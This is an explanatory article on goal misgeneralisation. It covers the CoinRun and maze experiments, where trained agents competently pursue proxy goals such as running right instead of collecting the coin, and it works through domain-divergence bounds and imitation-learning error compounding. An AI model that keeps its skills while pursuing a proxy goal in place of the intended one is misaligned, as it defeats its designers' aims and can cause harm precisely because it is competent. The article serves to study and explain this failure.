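# How the gap between training and deployment affects whether learned behaviour generalises

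## Why training data leave behaviour on new inputs open

A machine-learning system generalises when its learned behaviour carries over to inputs that were absent from training. It learns that behaviour from examples or by trial and error, rather than following instructions that a programmer wrote. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that turns each input into an output or an action. A chess program turns a position into a move, for example, and a chatbot turns the conversation so far into a reply. The *training distribution* is the set of inputs the system trains on, together with how often each occurs. The *deployment distribution* describes the inputs it meets in use in the same way. The two rarely match, because no training set covers every situation that later comes up.

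Perfect performance in training does not determine how a policy behaves on other inputs. Suppose a policy has learned the right action for every training input and will later meet ten new inputs, each with four possible actions. It could act on those ten inputs in 4¹⁰ ways, a little over a million, all consistent with the training data. Each way of extending the trained behaviour to the new inputs is a *completion*, and the *intended behaviour* is the completion the designers wanted.

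Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that training selects a network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, by their score on the training data. Two settings of the parameters can both score well there yet behave differently on later tests. Which one training finds depends on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from, and on *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learning process prefer one behaviour on new inputs to another when both fit the training data equally well. Every learning method has some inductive bias, because a process with none would pick at random among all the behaviours that fit.

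### The CoinRun experiment

The standard illustration comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. A program generates the levels, so a player cannot succeed by memorising one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play the game from the pixels on the screen. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. Touching the coin gave 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else gave any points. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

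The researchers then tested the trained agents (systems that act step by step in an environment) on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they ran to the right-hand end and generally passed the coin by. This happened across training runs with different random starts.

The reward matched the intended goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses, in retelling the case, that the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. The problem was that "collect the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" required the same moves in every training level, so training scores could not show which goal the agent had learned. "Run to the right-hand end" was a *proxy goal*, one that requires the same behaviour as the intended goal on most training inputs but not on some others. An input on which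 the two goals require different behaviour is a *distinguishing input*.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Training on such a level gives no signal against the proxy. By that definition, CoinRun's training set had no distinguishing levels, and placing the coin randomly in even a few training levels made the failure much rarer.

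Saying the agents "ignored the coin" is a slight overstatement. A character running right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. The trained agents missed the coin less often than that, so it had some influence on the policy, though far too little to produce the intended behaviour.

More than one proxy goal also fitted the training levels. An agent that heads for the wall and an agent that keeps moving right both reach the coin. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish between the two. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. But the training method also produces a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest just to the left of the wall and hardly changed whether or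 not there was a coin. The same training levels had therefore produced an agent that moved right and a critic that favoured being near the wall, although the intended goal was the coin.

### Lost competence and misdirected competence

A policy may simply stop working on new inputs. In slides presenting the study, Langosco and colleagues also showed this in CoinRun, by changing the contrast of the agent's input image. In this kind of failure, the character dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. By contrast, an agent that runs smoothly past a displaced coin is still skilled at the game. This second failure, in which a system stays competent on new inputs but pursues a proxy goal, is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) still uses essentially the same definition.

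An incompetent agent causes accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to bring about outcomes that an incompetent one would hardly ever reach. Langosco and colleagues considered the competent agent more dangerous for this reason.

Telling the failures apart requires some test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. Langosco and colleagues proposed one that compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. The quantity p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over all candidate rewards and weighted by their prior plausibility. The quantity p_dev(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is a device that follows a fixed rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred when the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged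 that the test is hard to use outside small environments, because nobody knows how to assign prior plausibility to every possible goal and the sums quickly become intractable.

Shah and colleagues offered a looser criterion with one extra requirement. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, by which they mean that a little further tuning would make it perform the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some goal other than the intended one. Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything. Throughout this literature, "pursuing a goal" describes what the behaviour achieves.

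Langosco and colleagues named two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work in a new setting, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet in realistic tasks. They are not sufficient, because a system trained under both might still learn the intended goal, such as reaching the coin.

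Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in stages. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, *pretraining* comes first and exposes a network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, giving it a broad base of information. *Fine-tuning* then trains the same network on a much smaller set of data chosen to shape its behaviour, using either worked examples or rewards for desirable outputs. The fine-tuning data therefore fix behaviour on only a small part of the inputs the model will meet. How it behaves on the rest may depend on what it learned in pretraining, a stage the CoinRun agents did not have.

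### Two claims about what decides the outcome

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online essay, asks whether anyone could have predicted from CoinRun's training levels that the agents would run past the coin. In May 2026, Brown and Young wrote that the field still had no principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines its behaviour in new environments, a gap they set out to narrow. This section presents two simple answers to the essay's question, each in its strongest form.

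The *divergence claim* is that the probability of the intended behaviour persisting in deployment depends only on how much the training and deployment distributions differ, and falls as that difference grows. *Domain divergence* is the general name for any measure of this difference.

The *complexity claim* is that learning arrives at the least complex completion that fits the training data, and that nothing else affects which completion it arrives at. *Complexity* means how much it takes to specify a completion. Anyone making the claim has to name a measure of complexity, such as description length, which is the length of the shortest program that would produce the behaviour.

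Published versions of the divergence claim are usually milder. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Domain Divergences* that performance in a new domain "largely depends" on divergence, and by performance they meant accuracy on language tasks such as tagging parts of speech. *A central AI alignment problem* makes a bolder, related claim. The essay predicts that once AI systems work really well in domains far beyond their training, their capability will carry over but their alignment, meaning their fidelity to what people intended, will not.

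A bias towards simple solutions gives grounds for both hope and concern about how models generalise. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, appealed to simplicity to explain why large models succeed on tasks far outside their training data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) warns that, because human values are complicated, the same bias may replace them with something simplistic and dangerous. It also points to a theory of statistical inference in which a simpler model can be preferred even when it fits the data less well, which is a stronger claim than that a bias towards simple solutions exists.

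*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, accepts the bias towards simplicity but denies that it helps goals generalise as much as it helps skills. The simplest algorithm that fits the data will contain a good description of the world, because the world is in a sense simple. It will probably not share the trainers' intended aims, because real training data are contaminated and an algorithm with exactly those aims would not get the best score. The essay therefore disputes a premise that both claims share, that the intended behaviour is among the completions that fit. The premise holds in CoinRun, so the game is a clean but rather forgiving test case.

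If the divergence claim is true, coin collecting in CoinRun should decline steadily as the test levels become less like the training levels, and two changes of equal size should reduce it equally. Suppose one change repaints the background of every level and leaves the coin at the end, while another moves the coin and leaves everything else alone. Repainting changes far more pixels. If agents still collected coins against new backgrounds but ran past coins that had been moved, that would be evidence against the claim under a pixel-based measure. A defender could answer that a better measure would give the coin's position more weight. That answer is fair provided the measure is fixed before anyone looks at the behaviour. Otherwise the claim is empty, because any failure that did not occur in training can be attributed afterwards to some difference from training.

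The original result tests the divergence claim only weakly. It compares levels like those in training with levels where the coin has moved, so it shows that some difference can be enough to cause failure, but not how failure grows with the size of the difference. The claim also gives no reason to expect that the character still runs to the wall when the coin has moved but gets stuck when the contrast changes.

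If the complexity claim is true and "move right" is the less complex completion, the agents should learn "move right" in every training run. "Move right" plausibly has the shorter description, since a policy that moves right does not have to recognise a coin, but the original study did not measure this. Langosco and colleagues wrote only that the proxy appeared to be easier to learn, and inferring simplicity from what the agent learned would make the claim true by definition. With a measure of complexity in place, it would count against the claim if agents learned a more complex completion, if training runs on identical data split between completions, or if the choice shifted with something other than complexity. Langosco and colleagues suggested one possible factor of this last kind. A proxy may be "denser" than the intended goal, in that it offers signs of progress more often, and a learner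 might settle on it for that reason even if it were no simpler.

Two details of the CoinRun results fit poorly with the complexity claim. First, the actor, which chooses moves, and the critic, which forecasts reward, learned different proxies from the same levels. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases, but a defender of the claim can reply that the two have different tasks, so the simplest solution for one need not be the simplest for the other. Second, the agents collected displaced coins more often than a policy blind to coins would have, so they had not learned exactly the rule "move right".

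The two claims differ most clearly over whether behaviour depends on how far the test levels are from the training levels. Suppose a trained agent is tested first on levels where the coin is just far enough from the agent's usual route that an agent following it would miss the coin, then on levels that differ more and more from the training levels but leave its skills intact. If the divergence claim is right, the intended behaviour should fade gradually across these tests. If the complexity claim is right, training has already fixed how the agent behaves on new levels, so it should miss the coin as reliably in the first test as in the last.

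## Measures of divergence and what they guarantee

The divergence claim needs a measure of difference that someone can choose before looking at behaviour. Domain adaptation, the study of machine learning systems trained on one kind of data and used on another, offers several such measures, along with theorems that relate them to error. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. A system trained on images from other scanners performs badly on the new scanner's images because they look different. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a spam filter trained on someone's work mailbox, which may mistake personal messages for spam when the same person installs it at home.

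In these examples *error* is the share of inputs that a policy gets wrong. Write P(x) for the probability of input x in the training distribution and Q(x) for its probability in deployment. Let e(x) be 1 if the policy gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then

training error = Σ P(x) e(x)

deployment error = Σ Q(x) e(x)

Both sums include the same mistakes by the policy, with different weights. This assumes that the right answer to a given input is the same in deployment as in training, a condition researchers call *covariate shift*. Training error here means the average error over the whole training distribution. Researchers estimate it on fresh examples from that distribution, since a policy may have memorised the examples it trained on.

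### Total variation and the density ratio

Suppose the work mailbox receives 70% business messages, 25% newsletters and 5% private messages, while the home mailbox receives 20%, 20% and 60%. Suppose also that each kind of message looks the same in both mailboxes.

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets B of |P(B) − Q(B)|

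Total variation runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. The two mailboxes differ most in their share of private messages, which is 5% at work and 60% at home, so the total variation is 0.55. The messages that the filter gets wrong are also a set, so their probability can rise by at most 0.55. A filter with 1% error at work therefore has at most 56% error at home.

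The *density ratio* of an input is Q(x)/P(x), the number of times as likely it is in deployment as in training. If this ratio never exceeds k, then Q(x) ≤ k P(x) for every input, and so

deployment error = Σ Q(x) e(x) ≤ k Σ P(x) e(x) = k × training error

With a training error of 0.1% and k = 50, deployment error is at most 5%. In the mailbox example, the ratio is about 0.3 for business messages, 0.8 for newsletters and 12 for private messages. The largest of these is k, so a filter with 1% error at work has at most 12% error at home.

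The filter reaches that 12% only if all its mistakes at work were on private messages. It would then have got a fifth of the private messages wrong, and since these make up 60% of messages at home, its error there would be 12%. If all its mistakes were on business messages, its error at home would be about 0.3%, lower than at work. Both results are compatible with the same shift and the same training error.

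Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in a few CoinRun training levels made agents much less likely to miss it in deployment, and the density ratio also helps to explain why. Suppose 2% of training levels and all deployment levels have a randomly placed coin. No level is then more than 50 times as likely in deployment as in training, so an agent that misses the coin in 0.1% of training levels will miss it in at most 5% of deployment levels. An agent that always runs right could not reach such a low training error, because it would miss most of the randomly placed coins. If no training level has a displaced coin, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

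Total variation and the largest density ratio can rank two shifts in opposite orders. If 99% of deployment inputs come from the training distribution and 1% are of a kind that never occurred in training, the largest density ratio is infinite, but the total variation is only 0.01, so error can rise by at most one percentage point. This shift is far smaller than the one between the mailboxes when measured by total variation, but far larger when measured by the largest density ratio. Anyone who makes the divergence claim therefore has to name a measure, as with the complexity claim.

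Other measures depend less on the single worst ratio. Redko and colleagues list a bound by Mansour and colleagues that uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable setting α. At α = 2, if the loss on any one input is at most 1, deployment error is at most the square root of the product of training error and the average density ratio over deployment inputs. For the mailboxes, this average is about 7.4 and the bound is about 27%, worse than the 12% above. The bound is more useful when a few rare inputs have enormous ratios. As α grows without limit, it becomes the bound with k. All these versions are of little use for open-ended text, where nobody can estimate the probability of each possible input.

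### The HΔH-divergence

Total variation is also hard to measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that a finite sample cannot give an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. For example, two samples of photographs will share no picture even if they come from the same distribution, so the set "all the pictures in sample one" has a frequency of 100% in the first sample and 0% in the second. Total variation is also stricter than necessary, because it covers every possible set of inputs, including sets that could never be the mistakes of any policy the learner might adopt.

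Their alternative starts from a class H of policies that the learner can choose from, each of which answers yes or no. Take any two policies h and h′ in the class and measure how often they disagree, first on training inputs and then on deployment inputs. The *HΔH-divergence* is twice the largest change in disagreement that any pair can produce:

d(P, Q) = 2 × max over h, h′ in H of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|

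The Δ stands for "symmetric difference", here the set of inputs on which one policy outputs yes and the other outputs no. The divergence ranges from 0 to 2 and is at most twice the total variation.

This definition fits the problem of competing completions. If two policies in H never disagree in training but disagree on 40% of deployment inputs (the distinguishing inputs), the divergence is at least 0.8. Repainting the backgrounds in CoinRun would add nothing to the divergence if every policy in H ignored them, but moving the coin would add a great deal if some policies in H tracked the coin and others did not. A defender of the divergence claim needs to settle in advance which differences count, and the choice of H does this.

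To estimate the divergence, researchers train a classifier to tell the two domains apart. They take equally many inputs from training and deployment, label the former 0 and the latter 1, and look for the classifier that best predicts the label. Nobody has to know the right answers to the original task. If the best classifier is wrong on a fraction r of these inputs, then

estimated d = 2 × (1 − 2r)

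A classifier that does no better than guessing has r = 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0. One that always identifies the domain gives 2. If the best classifier is wrong 42.5% of the time, the divergence is 0.3.

The estimate depends heavily on the kind of classifier. Redko and colleagues show two domains whose points intermingle so that a straight line cannot separate them but a curve separates them fairly well. These domains are close for a linear learner but far apart for a more flexible one. Strictly, the estimate requires the best classifier from the set of all disagreements between pairs of classifiers in H, which is richer than H itself. Finding that classifier is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues used an ordinary linear classifier in their experiments, and they note that this gives only a lower bound on the divergence. When a classifier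 fails to separate the domains, the reason may be that the classifier is weak rather than that the divergence is small.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David and colleagues use this divergence to limit deployment error. Let h* be the policy in H with the lowest sum of training error and deployment error, and let λ be that sum. Then every policy h in H satisfies

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

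The proof compares h with h* in three steps.

1. If h gets a deployment input wrong, then either h* also gets it wrong or the two disagree. So the deployment error of h is at most the deployment error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in deployment.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than the rate at which they disagree in training.
3. When two policies give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement in training is at most the sum of their training errors.

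Adding these up gives the training error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

Suppose h has a training error of 2%, h* is wrong on 0.5% of inputs in each domain (so λ is 1%), and half the divergence is 15%. Then h and h* disagree on at most 2.5% of training inputs. Adding half the divergence shows that they disagree on at most 17.5% of deployment inputs. Since h* is wrong on 0.5% of deployment inputs, h has a deployment error of at most 18%, which equals the bound's 2% + 15% + 1%.

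λ measures whether any single policy in the class suits both domains. It is small in a case like CoinRun, where "collect the coin" works everywhere. It is large when the training data reward something that is wrong in deployment, and no similarity between the inputs can make up for that. Covariate shift is not a condition of the theorem, because changes in the right answers show up in λ. The difficulty is that measuring λ takes deployment inputs with known right answers. As Ben-David and colleagues remark, anyone with enough of those would hardly need to rely on training data from elsewhere.

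One test of the theory used linear classifiers to label product reviews as positive or negative from the counts of their most common words and two-word phrases. The classifiers were trained on reviews of other products, such as books and DVDs, mixed with varying amounts of clothing reviews, and were always tested on clothing reviews. Error was higher when the other product's reviews were more distant from clothing reviews. This supports the milder form of the divergence claim, at least for a task on which one policy, counting positive and negative words, works for every product.

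The theory ranked the products sensibly, but its numerical values were too large to guarantee an error rate for any of them. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing. The calculation also left out λ, which the researchers judged negligible for this task, and an allowance for estimating the divergence from a limited sample. That allowance depends on the richness of the class, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601, and there were 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each product, so the allowance comes to about 9, although error can never exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews of each product.

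### Equal divergence with opposite results

All these results are upper bounds, so a large divergence allows for failure but does not predict it. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) illustrate this with a pair of cases in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner can only choose a cut-off, answering yes below it and no above it. Training inputs are spread evenly over the range. The right answer is no between 0.7 and 0.9, and yes everywhere else. The best cut-off for training is 0.7, which gives wrong answers only above 0.9, an error of 10%.

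In deployment every input lies between 0.9 and 1, where the learned policy always answers no. The policy is therefore always wrong if the right answer there is yes, and never wrong if it is no. Half the divergence is 0.9 in both cases, because a tenth of the training inputs and all the deployment inputs lie in that range. The Ben-David bound on the error rate is 1.2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing in either case.

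In the full proof, the inputs above 0.9 lie on a fine grid, with training on the odd-numbered points and deployment on the even-numbered ones, so no input occurs in both domains and no answer changes. Without the grid, a critic could object that in the successful case the right answers for those inputs have changed since training.

The two cases have the same training inputs and the same deployment inputs, so any measure that compares only inputs gives them the same value. This refutes the divergence claim, for all such measures, as a general law. Its defenders can still say that contrived cases like these are rare and that divergence is a good guide in practice. The product reviews give that reply some support, but it is a claim about which tasks occur in the world, and only experiments can test it.

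With enough data, giving more weight to the training examples that resemble deployment reduces the error in the failing case to almost zero, but it raises the error in the successful case from zero to nearly 100%. The learner cannot determine from the inputs which case it is in.

Low divergence does not guarantee generalisation either. In another example from the same paper, training uses the odd-numbered points of a grid across the whole range, where every answer is no, and deployment uses the even-numbered points, where every answer is yes. The divergence is close to zero because the points are so finely interleaved, yet a policy that is perfect in training is wrong almost everywhere in deployment. λ is close to 1 because no cut-off works for both sets of points.

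The bounds have two further limitations that matter for goal misgeneralisation. The Ben-David bound holds for every policy in H and takes no account of inductive bias. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that runs right get the same bound if they have the same training error, although only one fails in deployment. The bounds also apply to average error, which counts every mistake alike. An agent with a deployment error of 5% could fail one level in twenty by getting stuck or by competently pursuing the wrong goal.

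### Inputs that training never covers

Suppose a spam filter was trained on no Finnish messages, and 30% of the messages in its new mailbox are in Finnish. Consider two possible labellings that agree on every message in any other language, but one labels all Finnish messages as spam and the other labels them all as genuine. The training data are identical in both cases, so a given learning method must produce the same filter. Each of the filter's answers on a Finnish message is wrong under one of the two labellings. Its errors on Finnish messages under the two labellings therefore add up to 30% of the mailbox, so under at least one labelling it gets at least 15% of the mailbox wrong.

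*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general form of this argument. It applies whenever some set of inputs has zero probability in training and positive probability in deployment, and nothing else constrains the right answers on that set. More training data cannot help, because none of it would come from that set. Ben-David and colleagues prove that unlabelled deployment inputs are not enough either. They show that, without labelled examples from deployment, a guarantee needs both a small divergence and a small λ, and that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either.

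The argument still applies to a learner that prefers simple completions. This preference will lead it to choose one labelling of the Finnish messages, perhaps the one that treats them like other messages with similar links and senders. That labelling may well be right, but this depends on whether the world matches the learner's inductive bias, and the training data contain no evidence about that. Systems often succeed on unfamiliar inputs, so their assumptions must often hold. The theorem rules out only guarantees that hold without such assumptions.

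Zhao describes one way to limit the damage. The learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs, and must either produce a policy with low error or reject the deployment sample as too different. A rejection would tell the filter's owner that the filter cannot handle the new mailbox before any messages are lost.

### Mistakes that change later inputs

This section has so far assumed that the deployment distribution does not depend on the policy. That is reasonable for a spam filter, whose verdict on one message does not change which message arrives next, but an agent's actions affect the situations it meets later. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies this problem in systems that learn by copying an expert's actions. Such a system is trained on situations the expert encountered, but in deployment it faces the situations its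 own actions lead to.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the problem with a car in a racing game. A person drives around the track, and a learner fits a policy that turns each screen image into a steering angle. The policy predicts the person's steering accurately, even on images held back from training. Eventually it makes a small mistake, and the car drifts from the middle of the road. The person rarely drove there, so the images are unfamiliar and the next mistake is more likely. The car drifts further and often leaves the road.

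Total variation gives a way to work out how bad this can get. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations the expert would have reached. By step t, the chance that it has already made a mistake is at most (t − 1)ε. The total variation between its situations and the expert's is therefore also at most (t − 1)ε, and its error at step t is at most ε + (t − 1)ε = tε. Adding this up over T steps gives

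expected mistakes ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected number of mistakes over T steps would be only Tε, where ε is the probability of a mistake at each step. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10. Doubling T doubles Tε to 0.2 but quadruples T²ε to 40.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show this quadratic growth. One example is a road with a cliff edge, where a single wrong turn makes every later action a failure. Over 100 steps at ε = 0.1%, the policy makes about 4.9 mistakes on average, an error rate of nearly 5%. That average describes few individual drives, because about 90% contain no mistakes and the other 10% average about 51 each.

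This is again an upper bound, and a policy that can recover will do much better. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that teaches recovery. The learner drives, the expert records the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner then trains on all the data collected so far. Repeating this brings the training distribution closer to the situations the policy creates. Bagnell reports that in the racing game, ordinary copying led to three or four failures per lap, however much data was added from the expert's own driving. With the same number of examples from the expert, DAgger soon brought failures close to zero.

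The improvement depends on how well the expert could recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues prove that if a policy has error ε on the situations it creates for itself, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On an open road the expert can steer back within a few steps, so u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. At the cliff edge even the expert can't undo the mistake, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is then T²ε again.

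## Shifts that separate the intended goal from a proxy goal

Divergence measures how much the inputs change, but whether a proxy goal causes failure also depends on what changes. In a version of CoinRun, every training level could have grey walls and a coin at the right-hand end. In one deployment distribution, half the levels have red walls and every coin stays at the end. In another, the walls stay grey, but half the levels have the coin on a high ledge that a character running right never touches. Both distributions put half their probability on levels that never occur in training, so both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the training distribution and an infinite maximum density ratio.

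A policy that always runs right, whatever the colour of the walls, collects every coin in the red-wall case but only half of them in the ledge case. A larger shift can even do less harm. Painting the walls red in every level raises total variation to 1, but the policy still collects every coin. It misses a tenth of the coins when the coin is moved to a ledge in a tenth of levels, even though total variation is then only 0.1.

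The HΔH-divergence does not distinguish the two shifts either, if H is as rich as the set of policies a large neural network can learn. Some pairs of policies in such a class disagree only on red-walled levels, and others disagree only when the coin has moved. If the policies make a yes-or-no decision in each level, the divergence is therefore 1 for both shifts.

A change of colour can separate the intended goal from a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. If the designers had wanted it to reach lines, the new colour would have exposed a proxy goal, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

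Research on image classification draws a related distinction. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, considered features z that do not determine the right answer y, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. *Diversity shift* comes from values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions. *Correlation shift* comes from values that occur in both but whose link with the right answer changes:

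diversity shift = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|, over values z found in only one distribution

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(P(z) Q(z)) Σ |P(y|z) − Q(y|z)|, over values z found in both

Suppose half the digits are red and half green, both in training and in deployment. In training, 90% of red digits are high and 90% of green digits are low. In deployment, 90% of red digits are low and 90% of green digits are high. Diversity shift is 0 because each colour is as common as before, but correlation shift is 0.8, and a classifier that looks only at colour drops from 90% accuracy to 10%. In CoinRun, red walls are a diversity shift. Moving the coin is closer to a correlation shift, since every level still has a right-hand end but it no longer shows where the coin is.

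Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 methods that other researchers had designed for unfamiliar data. Most of the methods beat ordinary training on no more than one of the two kinds of shift, and any gains were small. On four datasets dominated by diversity shift, the best method averaged 71.1% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for ordinary training.

### Distinguishing levels in training and deployment

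Abdel Sadek and colleagues developed a version of this distinction for goals. A policy's *return* on a level is the total reward it collects there, with later rewards counting slightly less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a return under the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible. A CoinRun level with the coin on a ledge qualifies even for a large C, because an agent can run to the end as fast as possible, miss the coin and get no reward under the intended goal.

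In a *proxy-distinguishing shift*, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the theory assumes only that it produces a policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. The theorem states that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within that tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls short of the best deployment return by more than βC.

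The proof constructs such a policy. On non-distinguishing levels, it acts optimally for the proxy goal, which is also optimal for the intended goal, so it loses nothing. On distinguishing levels, it pursues the proxy at the expense of the intended goal. It loses at most 1 on each of these levels, which make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of levels. With α = 1%, ε = 2%, β = 90% and C = 0.5, the policy loses on average at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

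This result is consistent with the density-ratio bound. If all deployment levels are distinguishing and come from the same distribution as the distinguishing levels in training, the bound limits the deployment loss to ε/α. When ε is at least as large as α, this limit is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. By the theorem, complete pursuit of the proxy is possible in exactly this range.

The share α affects what the system learns, because only distinguishing levels can penalise the proxy during training. The share β affects only how often a wrong completion shows. An agent that has learned to run right looks perfect if β is 0, but the same agent fails on up to one level in a hundred if β is 1% and can fail on every level if β is 100%.

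Total variation does not separate these roles. If the two distributions differ only in their share of distinguishing levels, total variation is β − α. It is 0.5 when α = 0% and β = 50%, and also when α = 30% and β = 80%. No training level penalises running right in the first case, whereas 30% of them can in the second.

Testing on fresh levels from the training distribution may not reveal a proxy goal, because the share α of levels that distinguish it from the intended goal is the same as in training. If α is 0, no number of such tests will reveal the proxy, and even if α is 0.1%, a test on 1,000 levels will include only about one that could reveal it.

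### The maze experiments

The theorem does not show how small α has to be before real training goes wrong. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, but they did not test any smaller share above zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a much wider range in three simulated environments, each with a mouse in a 13-by-13 maze whose walls were placed at random.

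In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and can be anywhere in the maze in distinguishing ones. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish share a square in non-distinguishing levels and are usually apart in distinguishing ones. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting them all wastes time.

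The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They trained each agent for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and tested it on levels from the distinguishing generator, so β was close to 100%. The ordinary method, *domain randomisation*, draws training levels at random from a fixed distribution.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training learned the intended goal |
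|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | touch the coin | run right | 2%, the smallest share above zero they tried |

Below these shares, the maze agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy goal. They had kept their skills but were using them to pursue the wrong goal.

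These results are strong evidence against the divergence claim when divergence is measured by total variation. Nearly all test levels were distinguishing, so total variation was about 1 − α. Raising α from 0 to 10% lowered it only from about 1 to about 0.9, yet that was enough in all three mazes to replace the proxy goal with the intended one. The largest density ratio fits the results better, because it falls from infinity to about 10 over the same range. But no single ratio marks the boundary between the two goals, since the ratio had to fall to about 10 in two of the mazes and only to about 100 in the third.

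Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralising when ordinary training continued beyond 200 million steps. This agrees with the theorem if longer training reduces the tolerance ε. At smaller values of α, extra training helped less, and even after 1.5 billion steps ordinary training was less reliable than most of the regret-based methods described below were after 200 million.

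The share α is defined relative to a particular proxy. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region in the upper right corner and varied its size. Any region larger than one cell produces levels that separate "go to the exact corner" from "go to the cheese". The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that a looser proxy, such as "go to the upper right and look for cheese there", fitted almost every training level.

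### The part played by inductive bias

The theorem shows that a misgeneralising policy can lie within the tolerance, but not that training will produce it. Other policies within the same tolerance pursue the intended goal. Which of these policies training produces depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they did not model.

One of their experiments shows how much this omission matters. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. The main experiments used one grid for the cheese and six identical grids for the dish, to encourage the agent to rely on the dish. With only one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small α. Adding copies made it much more prone to misgeneralise. The extra grids contained no new information and left the mazes, the rewards and α unchanged, so neither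 the share of distinguishing levels nor the size of the shift can explain the difference.

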